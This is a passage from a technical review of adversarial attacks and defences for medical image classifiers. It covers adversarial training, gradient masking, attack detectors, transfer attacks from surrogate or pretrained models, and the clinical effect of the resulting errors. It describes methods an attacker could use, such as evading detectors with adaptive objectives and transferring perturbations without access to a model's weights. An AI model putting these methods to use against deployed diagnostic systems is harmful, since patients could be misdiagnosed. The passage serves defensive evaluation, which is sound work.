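The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack. FGSM needs one extra backward pass per batch, while seven-step PGD needs seven. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used seven-step PGD on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound.

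*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that training on FGSM and PGD images cut the attack success rate by 58% and clean accuracy by 12%. Training took about 1.8 times as long as usual. One extra pass per batch would account for that increase, so most of the training attacks may have been single-step.

Dong and colleagues trained their retinal and skin models with PGD at 8/255. The table compares their ResNet-18 models before and after adversarial training.

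| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Defended, FGSM at 8/255 | Defended, AutoAttack at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina, 2 classes | 71.3% | 58.8% | 45.4% | 42.1% |
| Retina, 4 classes | 50.0% | 46.7% | 35.8% | 28.3% |
| Skin, 2 classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Skin, 3 classes | 60.0% | 52.0% | 25.5% | 20.9% |

The undefended models were at most 1.6% accurate under AutoAttack at this budget, so the training had a large effect. FGSM also became a better measure of robustness, overstating accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points. PGD training makes the loss more nearly linear within the budget, so repeated steps gain less over a single step.

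The defended models are still poor classifiers. In a two-class task, a program that gave every image the more common label would be right at least half the time, with or without an attack. The defended retinal model was 58.8% accurate on clean photographs and fell below 50% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training, however, did not lower the AUC of Dong and colleagues' 14-disease chest X-ray model on clean images. The undefended model scored 71.0%, compared with 71.4% after training at 8/255 and 73.6% after training at 4/255. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations act as useful extra training data because X-rays resemble one another so closely. Under PGD, the model trained at 8/255 had an AUC of 67.1% at a budget of 1/255, 53.1% (little better than chance) at 4/255, and 35.5% (worse than chance) at 8/255, the budget it had trained on.

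Larger networks were more accurate under attack after adversarial training. On four-class retinal images at 8/255, a wide 28-layer ResNet kept 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.2% for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Rodriguez and colleagues' advice to choose a simple model concerned undefended networks, so it does not apply to a team that has the resources for adversarial training.

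### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

The best recent evidence on this trade-off comes from Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They trained a wide 16-layer ResNet on each of five MedMNIST collections, which included CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue images, and searched extensively for good training settings. Their defence was TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss has two parts:

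ℓ(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first part rewards correct labels on clean images. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities, and β sets the balance between the two parts. They set β to 5 and computed δ with ten PGD steps at 4/255.

Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the defended models kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), while the undefended ones kept at most 0.04%. The defence lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on slides of bowel tissue and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OCT images.

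To find out what the defended models had lost, Mouton and colleagues took each training image that an ordinary network classified correctly, chose a random class, and used PGD to make the network output that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class, although it still looked like the old one. Networks trained only on these images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on unaltered bowel slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The faint patterns that an attack can reverse therefore help to predict the diagnosis, and a model that doesn't use them loses some accuracy.

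The loss may be worthwhile if the images a hospital takes differ from the training images. On test images degraded by blur, noise, compression or changed contrast, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 27.72% to 60.90% for OCT and from 24.89% to 45.78% for bowel slides, but did not raise it for pneumonia X-rays. The degradations were artificial, and training the ordinary networks on them might have closed part of the gap. All the images were only 32 pixels wide. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grow with image size, which suggests that full-sized images would be harder to defend at 4/255.

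Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by combining PGD training with ordinary image alterations. Their method trains the model to label attacked images correctly and penalises it when its predictions differ between the clean, altered and attacked versions of an image. They report better robustness than six other training methods on all three kinds of scan, and accuracy on clean images stayed high. They tested with 20-step PGD but not AutoAttack, so the advantage might shrink under a stronger attack.

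### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM instead of PGD can fail suddenly. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter described how a network trained on single-step attacks can lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within a short stretch of training, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

The made-up curve m(u) shows why training does not correct the problem. With a budget of eight levels, training computes the loss only at u = 8, where the right class has a probability of 0.90 and the loss is about 0.1. The loss on the clean image is higher, at about 0.4. Because the loss at the attacked point is already low, training does little to change the model there, although the model mislabels the image at u = 3. A network can satisfy the objective if its loss curves so that it is low at the full step, even if the network is not robust to smaller steps.

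Catastrophic overfitting is hard to notice if the final test also uses FGSM. In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo trained three networks on attacked MedMNIST images and tested them with FGSM alone, which they chose for its speed and ease of use. Their conclusion that the defences improve robustness to FGSM may well be true, but the test could not have revealed whether the networks still failed under repeated steps. Running PGD on a small batch of images during training would catch catastrophic overfitting early.

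### Gradient masking and how to expose it

Catastrophic overfitting is one cause of gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but an attacker cannot find them by following the model's gradients. Very large scores can also mask gradients. With two classes, the image gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. If p_y is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 can have this effect without moving its decision boundary.

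Yenumala and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities and tends to enlarge the scores in this way. Compressing or rounding the image before classification causes a similar problem, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

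Li and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, describe masking as a defense, reasoning that an attack fails if it cannot compute the gradient. Masking does stop FGSM, but an attacker can still use the Square attack or gradients from another model.

Their own defence was to train on images with added random noise. FGSM lowered accuracy on breast cancer slides from 98.90% to 10.99% for the undefended network, and from 96.70% to 27.47% for the noise-trained one. These percentages fit a test set of 91 slides, so the defended network classified 15 more attacked slides correctly. All the attacked slides showed cancer, so even the defended network missed nearly three-quarters of the cancers. Without a PGD test, we can't tell whether the network was robust on those 15 slides or whether a single step failed to find perturbations that would have fooled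 it.

Several results suggest that an attack is too weak to measure robustness:

- Accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, or rises with the budget.
- Repeated steps do no more damage than a single step.
- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays high at enormous budgets. At half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class.

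These checks can reveal a weak attack even when no defence is masking the gradients. On Dong and colleagues' undefended two-class retinal model at 8/255, white-box FGSM reduced accuracy to 24.2%, while PGD images computed on a different network reduced it to 10.4%.

### A skin benchmark with conflicting results

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five networks to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, both normally and adversarially with 10-step PGD at 2/255. They tested the networks on 660 images with an attack budget of 4/255. The normally trained ResNet-50 was 65.00% accurate under FGSM and 0.91% accurate under PGD. The table gives the results after adversarial training.

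| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Reduced AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

Neethunath and colleagues list only two of AutoAttack's four attacks in their settings, the PGD version with cross-entropy loss and the Square attack, although they describe their test as the full gold standard. One of the other two uses a loss that divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it cannot run on a two-class model. Adding the missing attacks could only have lowered the accuracies in the last column.

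ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B2 were all 15 to 34 percentage points more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. This may be the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, in which a network uses the perturbation to identify the correct label. The clean results fit this explanation. Training failed for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2, whose AUCs on clean images were 0.45 and 0.39, worse than guessing. EfficientNet-B2 was also less accurate than calling every lesion benign.

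ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, is the only one of the five networks with a believable pattern. Its accuracy fell a little with each stronger attack, and the defence lowered its clean accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that its architecture makes it easier to defend and that lightweight networks are exceptionally difficult to defend.

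The benchmark does not establish either claim, because all the networks were trained only once, with the same settings, and those settings clearly did not suit every network. MobileNetV2 correctly labelled only one of the 660 images under the reduced AutoAttack. But Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained MobileNetV2 kept 23.2% accuracy on three classes of skin lesion at twice the budget, so different training could probably have made the benchmark's MobileNetV2 more robust.

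### Detecting attacked images

A hospital could leave the classifier as it is and try to reject attacked images before they reach it. Ma and colleagues turned to detection partly because newer attacks had wholly or partly defeated most other defences. Their most successful detector measures how close an image's internal features z(x) lie to those of training images in the same class, X_k, using a kernel density:

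K(x) = (1/|X_k|) · Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²), summed over the images x′ in X_k

The detector treats an image with a low density as suspicious because the image is unlike the training images of the class the model assigns to it. Against FGSM, the detector's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one, was 100% on retinal photographs, 99.29% on chest X-rays and 100% on skin images.

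Ma and colleagues attribute this success to the simple patterns that medical images produce inside the model. They mapped which areas of an image influenced the output. Attacks on photographs shifted the influence to other parts of the same object, while attacks on medical images shifted it from the lesion to unrelated areas. The resulting features were outliers.

Detection performance also depended on the detector. Another detector, based on the distances between an image's features and their nearest neighbours, reached an AUC of only 64.83% against FGSM on skin images but 92.72% against PGD. The stronger attack may have been easier to detect because it pushed the features further from those of clean images.

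The evidence for some of the figures is weak. The skin test used at most 107 normal images. Ma and colleagues also report perfect detection for detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images and tested on other attacks, but they used the same normal images for training and testing, so the detectors could have memorised them. Even an excellent detector would raise many false alarms if attacks were rare. If one image in 10,000 were an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal images, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

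Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five detectors on cancer images from CT, mammography and MRI. At a perturbation budget of 0.004, a ResNet detector distinguished FGSM images from normal ones with 99.3% accuracy on CT and 100% on mammograms, but only 73.3% on MRI, where guessing would give 50%. Detection became less reliable as the perturbations shrank, but Joel and colleagues note that smaller perturbations also fool the classifier less often.

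They also compared detection with PGD-based adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images:

| Images | No defence | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammography | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Joel and colleagues removed images that the detector flagged and counted only wrongly flagged clean images against it. A perfect detector would therefore score the classifier's ordinary clean accuracy, 75.4% for CT, without diagnosing any attacked scans, whereas an adversarially trained model would have to diagnose those scans correctly to reach the same score. For a patient, a rejected scan means a delay or a human reading, which is safer than a wrong label but less useful than a correct one.

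The main objection to both detection studies is that the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can include its suspicion score D in the objective and search for the perturbation that maximises

ℓ(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

where λ sets how much effort goes into avoiding detection. PGD can do this directly if the detector is differentiable, as a kernel density is.

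Carlini and Wagner tested the objection on digits and small photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They bypassed ten detection methods, including kernel density, with attacks that took the detectors into account. Yao and colleagues did the same for medical images in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their attack on retinal photographs and chest X-rays changed the label while keeping the internal features close to those of normal images, and it evaded several detectors. The features that reveal ordinary attacks on medical images are easy to alter, so an attacker can also move them back towards normal.

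## Transfer experiments: attacks made on a different model

Keeping a classifier's weights secret prevents white-box attacks but not transfer attacks. A transfer attack needs no trial queries, so the supplier's logs would contain no sign of it until the attacked image arrived.

### How a perturbation carries over

Two separately trained networks have different weights, but their image gradients are lists over the same input pixels, so the entries can be compared one by one. Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient and g for the target's. FGSM on the surrogate produces the perturbation ε · sign(ĝ). By the linear approximation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the target's loss then changes by

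ε Σ_i sign(ĝ_i) g_i

A pixel where the two signs agree adds ε|g_i| to the target's loss, and a pixel where they differ subtracts the same amount. Dividing by the white-box rise, ε Σ|g_i|, gives the share of the white-box effect that carries over:

A = Σ_i sign(ĝ_i) g_i / Σ_i |g_i|

The four-pixel classifier from the theory section can serve as the target. Its score was 0.35, and white-box FGSM with ε = 0.06 made it miss the disease. Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate with the weights below.

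| Pixel | Target's weight | Surrogate's weight | Change to the pixel | Effect on the target's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −3 | −1.5 | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The target's score falls by 0.33, to 0.02, so the classifier still detects the disease. The attack succeeds if the attacker raises ε to 0.07. A is 5.5/6.5, or 0.85. If the surrogate had the wrong sign at pixel 4 instead of pixel 3, three of the four signs would still agree, but A would be only 0.08, because agreement matters most where the target's gradient is large.

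In a full-sized image, an attack can transfer even if the signs of the two models' gradients agree only slightly more often than chance. If all the target's gradient entries have the same magnitude and 55% of the signs agree, A is 0.10. An attack that needs half a grey level with the target's weights then needs five levels without them. The transferred attack is still about 39 times as effective as random noise of the same amplitude. *Curls & Whey* (2019) warns that the gradients of different models may be orthogonal (at right angles). If the surrogate's entries are also equal in magnitude, an A of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so an attack can work even when the gradients are nearly orthogonal.

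Two networks' gradient signs agree more often than chance if both networks rely on the same faint patterns in the data. Mouton and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports this for medical images, because newly trained networks learned a usable diagnosis from patterns that an attack on another network had added to the images.

Besides alignment, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* lists two factors that affect transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, which determines the effect of a white-box attack, and the other is how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. The loss of a complex surrogate may have many irregular peaks whose positions depend on the training images. An attack that climbs one of those peaks may not affect the target, so simpler models often make better surrogates.

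### A test on three kinds of medical image

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how transfer changes as the surrogate becomes less like the target. Their models detected diabetic retinopathy that needs a referral (88,702 retinal photographs), labelled 14 findings plus "no finding" on chest X-rays (112,120 images), and detected spread of breast cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes (327,680 patches).

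The researchers set aside test images and divided the rest into two halves with no patients in common. They trained two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and attacked them with FGSM and 20-step PGD. The attacker never queried the target model or saw its weights. As a control, they shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern.

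The table gives the target's AUC when the target and the surrogate both started from random weights and trained on the same half of the data. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the two perturbation budgets are about 2.5 and 7.7 grey levels. The published figures match an average over surrogates with the target's architecture and surrogates with the other architecture.

| Images | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | Shuffled FGSM, ε = 0.02 | FGSM, ε = 0.06 | PGD, ε = 0.06 | Shuffled FGSM, ε = 0.06 |
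| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Lymph node | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

At ε = 0.02, the shuffled perturbations had almost no effect, so nearly all the damage came from the pattern computed on the surrogate. At ε = 0.06, the shuffled FGSM perturbation lowered the retinal AUC to 0.73, so part of the attack's effect at this ε is ordinary image corruption.

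Bortsova and colleagues used ε = 0.02 in their remaining experiments because it was the largest value at which they still found the changes subtle. They noted that, in networks with random starting weights, transfer attacks became visible before they reached full strength, and suggested that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to their weights. Pretrained networks behaved differently.

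### Shared pretraining

The next experiment varied whether each network started from ImageNet weights or random ones. The table gives AUC at ε = 0.02, averaged over FGSM and PGD.

| Target's start | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Same architecture, ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Same architecture, random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
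| ImageNet | Other architecture, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Other architecture, random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Same architecture, random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Same architecture, ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random | Other architecture, random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | Other architecture, ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

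When both retinal models had the same architecture and started from ImageNet weights, the attack reduced the target model's AUC from 0.94 to zero. White-box PGD had also reduced the AUC of Finlayson and colleagues' X-ray model to zero, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gave this retinal model no protection.

For the pretrained retinal model, shared pretraining mattered more than shared architecture. Attacks made on a pretrained surrogate with a different architecture lowered the target's AUC to 0.24, while attacks made on a randomly initialized surrogate with the same architecture lowered it only to 0.80. The smaller drop also shows that the pretrained target was not vulnerable to every perturbation.

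Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why pretraining helps the attacker. Two copies of one architecture start from identical ImageNet weights, and fine-tuning may not move them far apart. The networks may also keep features learned from ImageNet, so they respond to the same patterns in a medical image. Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 have different layers and so cannot start from identical weights, which means retained features probably explain at least the transfer between those two.

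The researchers also observed that attacks transferred better between pretrained models on the kinds of image where pretraining helped more. ImageNet weights raised clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal photographs and 0.03 on X-rays. They did not raise it on lymph node patches, where attacks transferred less well between pretrained models of the same architecture than between randomly initialized ones. Three kinds of image are too few to establish a rule, and one later result does not fit the pattern. With a tenth of the training data, pretraining slightly lowered clean AUC on lymph node patches, from 0.81 to 0.79, but made the target model a little more vulnerable.

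Other work supports treating public pretrained weights as a risk. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads a public encoder, the pretrained part of a network, and uses it to attack any classifier built on it, even one that has been fine-tuned. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* used everyday photographs to build universal perturbations, each a single pattern that works on many images. These fooled fine-tuned classifiers of skin lesions, OCT scans and chest X-rays, so such an attacker does not need medical images.

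The large pathology models that have replaced ImageNet networks in some products may also be vulnerable to transferred attacks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* optimised a single pattern on the UNI2-h model, and the pattern also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on six other models. That attack took many optimisation steps, so it does not show how well FGSM would transfer between these models.

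### Different training data

Earlier medical experiments, including those by Finlayson, Paschali, Asgari Taghanaki and their colleagues, trained the surrogate on the same images as the target. An outsider could do that only if the supplier had trained the target on public data. Bortsova and colleagues also trained surrogates on the half of each collection not used to train the target, and on half of that half. All the networks in this table started from random weights, and the figures are again AUC at ε = 0.02.

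| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | The target's own | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Others, about as many | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Others, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Other | The target's own | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other | Others, about as many | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
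| Other | Others, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Changing the training images weakened the attack on all three kinds of image. The effect was about as large as that of changing the architecture on retinal photographs, but smaller on X-rays and lymph node patches. The two halves of the data came from the same public collection, with the same mix of cameras, scanners and labelling habits. A hospital's private archive would probably differ more from any images an outsider could collect, so the attack might transfer even less well.

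Private data gave much less protection to a pretrained retinal model. The researchers trained targets on about 3,900 retinal photographs and attacked them with surrogates trained on about 39,000 others. The pretrained target's AUC fell from 0.88 on clean images to 0.13 when the attack came from a pretrained surrogate with the same architecture, and to 0.45 when it came from a pretrained surrogate with the other architecture. Under the same-architecture attack, AUC fell less for pretrained targets on the other image types, from 0.69 to 0.58 on X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 on lymph node patches.

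The attack hardly changed the AUC of the retinal target with random starting weights, which fell from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier that weak is of little use. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider private data, custom architectures and random starting weights if performance does not suffer much. A team with a few thousand retinal photographs can't meet that condition with random starting weights, because pretraining supplies most of its model's diagnostic ability. It would need a defence such as adversarial training instead.

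### The missing baseline in a study of 3,500 configurations

The April 2026 study by Curl and colleagues also included a much larger transfer experiment. It paired each of four convolutional networks with itself and the others (16 pairs of source and target), and did the same with three vision transformers (nine pairs). It tested each pair on four image collections with five budgets and seven attacks, for a total of 3,500 configurations.

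In the white-box setting, FGSM succeeded 91.5% of the time and the five repeated-step attacks at least 97.7%. When transferred to a different model, the six attacks that used a single surrogate succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time. As in the white-box setting, transfer success barely changed as the budget rose sixteenfold, staying between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers.

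Curl and colleagues base their conclusion that perturbation size matters little on models without medical fine-tuning and on a success rate that includes images misclassified before the attack. They do not report clean accuracy or explain how they matched ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the 5 to 14 medical ones. A model that guessed at random would misclassify 80% of images when there are five classes, 86% with seven and 89% with nine, so success rates around 81% could appear without any attack.

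To see how the flat curve could arise, suppose a model mislabels 750 of 1,000 images before the attack, and the attack leaves all 750 wrong.

| Budget | Right before the attack | Of these, wrong after it | All wrong labels | Success by Curl and colleagues' count | Success among images first labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 250 | 0 | 750 | 75.0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 250 | 5 | 755 | 75.5% | 2% |
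| 32/255 | 250 | 40 | 790 | 79.0% | 16% |

The attack's success rate rises eightfold between the two budgets, yet the error rate that includes mistakes made before the attack rises only from 75.5% to 79.0%, the published range for convolutional networks. The figure of 750 is invented, but the example shows that the published range is compatible with a strong effect of perturbation size. Bortsova and colleagues found such an effect in models that had learned their tasks. Under transferred FGSM, AUC on lymph node patches fell from 0.70 at ε = 0.01 to 0.33 at ε = 0.06.

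The missing baseline also undermines the claim that attacks transfer more easily between transformers. On chest X-rays, attacks on transformers succeeded 100% of the time in both settings, compared with 52.8% for transfer between convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues attribute this gap to the X-ray collection allowing several labels per image, but the success rate would also be 100% if the transformers had misclassified every X-ray before the attack.

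The seventh attack, an ensemble, reached 92.3% in transfer and 93.4% in the white-box setting, and the researchers therefore recommend combining surrogates. However, the ensemble combined the gradients of all the models in a family, and every target belonged to the family used to attack it. If the researchers did not exclude the target, the 92.3% is not a transfer result, because the ensemble used the target's own gradient.

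These problems have less effect on comparisons between attacks on the same models and images, because the mistakes the models made before the attack are the same in each case. FGSM's lower white-box success is therefore probably real. To test the effect of perturbation size, the researchers would need to fine-tune the models and count only images that each model labelled correctly before the attack.

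Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, computed FGSM perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained to detect COVID-19 on X-rays and tested them on EfficientNet-B0. At ε = 0.01, EfficientNet-B0 was 79.2% accurate and ResNet-50 was 91.6% accurate. The researchers took this as a sign that ResNet-50 is more robust, but they report no clean accuracy, so EfficientNet-B0 may have been less accurate before the attack.

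The errors also look unusual for FGSM, which should push images of both classes towards the wrong answer when it uses true labels. At ε = 0.1 the ResNet-50 labelled all 2,631 COVID-19 images correctly but labelled 2,597 of the 2,628 normal images as COVID-19. The network may have classified any image with added noise as COVID-19, which a shuffled control like that of Bortsova and colleagues would have revealed.

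### Do one-step attacks transfer better than repeated ones?

Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, and concluded that single-step attacks were best against a model the attacker cannot access. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that a team in a later contest attributed the difference to overfitting, because repeated steps reach a peak in the surrogate's loss that other models may not share. A single step avoids this problem but is a cruder attack.

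The team added momentum, which combines a running total of earlier gradients with each new one so that the attack keeps to directions that persist over several steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks how much this helps on everyday photographs, using 1,000 images attacked at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of images that each model mislabelled, and the last column averages the results for the seven undefended targets.

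| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Ten repeated steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 54.6% |

Variance tuning replaces the gradient at each step with an estimate of its average over nearby images, which smooths out irregularities in the surrogate. FGSM transferred better than plain repeated steps but worse than either improved version. These percentages also include images that the target misclassified before the attack. The low figures for ViT show that it made few such mistakes, and they cannot explain differences between attacks on the same target.

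In medical studies that report performance on clean images, FGSM has a smaller advantage over plain iterative attacks. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* tested a target model trained on the same X-ray collection as the surrogate. The target's accuracy fell from 87% on clean images to 64% under transferred FGSM and 67% under transferred PGD, while the surrogate's fell to 8% under both. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiment, FGSM was clearly better at ε = 0.02 only on retinal photographs, and PGD was better on X-rays at ε = 0.06.

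Part of FGSM's advantage comes from making larger changes to the image, since PGD can leave many pixels short of the limit, ε. Bortsova and colleagues found that FGSM altered images more than PGD at the same ε, measured by structural similarity. Their PGD also used steps of 0.01, half the limit at ε = 0.02, so smaller steps might have changed the comparison. *SoK* (2023), a critique of how researchers evaluate attacks made without access to the target model, advises running iterative attacks until their success stops rising and comparing attacks by computing time.

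Neither medical experiment used momentum or variance tuning. If those methods help as much on X-rays and retinal photographs as on everyday images, an outsider with a good surrogate could do more damage than the transferred FGSM attacks did.

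## Clinical impact: error types, image quality and reader studies

Accuracy under attack counts every wrong label equally, but the consequences for a patient depend on whether the classifier missed a disease, raised a false alarm or confused one disease with another, and on whether a doctor catches the mistake. Most attack studies report only accuracy, AUC or a success rate. Some break the errors down by diagnosis, and a few showed altered images to clinicians.

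### Error types in a COVID-19 classifier

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, an audit from May 2026, lists its FGSM results by diagnosis. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet-121 on 600 chest X-rays from the public COVID-QU-Ex collection, divided equally among COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia and normal images. They tested the network on 50 other images of each class. At ε = 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% in one table and 61.3% in another. The results by class match the lower figure, which is 92 correct labels out of 150.

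| True class | Correct before the attack | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | 100% | 72% |
| Other pneumonia | 90% | 70% |
| Normal | 78% | 42% |

The harm also depends on which wrong label each image received. For clean images, the published precision figures (the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it) are detailed enough to reconstruct all 16 errors. For attacked images, the paper's text reports the two most worrying confusions, in which the network labelled 24 normal images and 13 COVID-19 images as other pneumonia. Subtraction shows that it labelled one COVID-19 image as normal. The text does not give the split of the 15 mislabelled pneumonia images between COVID-19 and normal, so two of the totals below are ranges.

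| Error | Images at risk | Before the attack | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed disease (diseased image labelled normal) | 100 | 2 | 1 to 16 |
| Confusion between the two diseases | 100 | 3 | 13 to 28 |
| False alarm (normal image labelled diseased) | 50 | 11 | 29 |

The attack increased false alarms, but it may not have caused any additional missed disease. The classifier labelled 13 COVID-19 images as other pneumonia, which the researchers describe as missed diagnoses. A hospital might fail to isolate those patients, but a doctor would probably still look at them because the classifier marked their lungs as diseased. By contrast, a patient whose X-ray is labelled normal may get no further attention.

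The test set contained twice as many diseased images as normal ones, a ratio unlike that in most clinics. If 950 of 1,000 patients were healthy and the other 50 were split equally between COVID-19 and other pneumonia, the classifier would raise 209 false alarms on clean images (22% of 950) and 551 (58%) if an attacker altered every image. On clean images, it would also flag 49 of the 50 diseased patients, so 19% of its alarms would be right. Under attack, only 7% to 8% would be right. Accuracy would fall from 79% to 43%, a larger drop than on the test set, because most patients would be healthy and the network did worst on healthy patients.

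This calculation assumes that the attacker alters every image. If the attacker altered one image in 100, the expected number of false alarms would rise only from 209 to about 212.

The estimates also come from only 50 normal X-rays. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 13% to 35% on clean images, or about 120 to 335 false alarms among the 950 healthy patients. Under attack, it is 44% to 71%, or about 420 to 670 false alarms. The attack therefore raises this network's false-alarm rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that training on 200 images per class may have caused overfitting, and a network trained on more of the collection's 85,318 images might behave differently.

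The size of the perturbation is unclear too. The researchers equate ε = 0.021 with 2.1% of the intensity range, but this value corresponds to about 0.5% if they ran the attack on the ImageNet-normalised values.

They call ε = 0.021 a "clinical danger zone", but it is only the smallest perturbation they tried, and they set no clinical criterion for danger. They also suggest that hospital systems may already operate in this zone, because scanner calibration and image compression change pixels by similar amounts. That does not follow, since random changes do far less damage than gradient-sign changes of the same size. Testing the classifier on recalibrated or compressed X-rays would show whether these ordinary changes cause errors.

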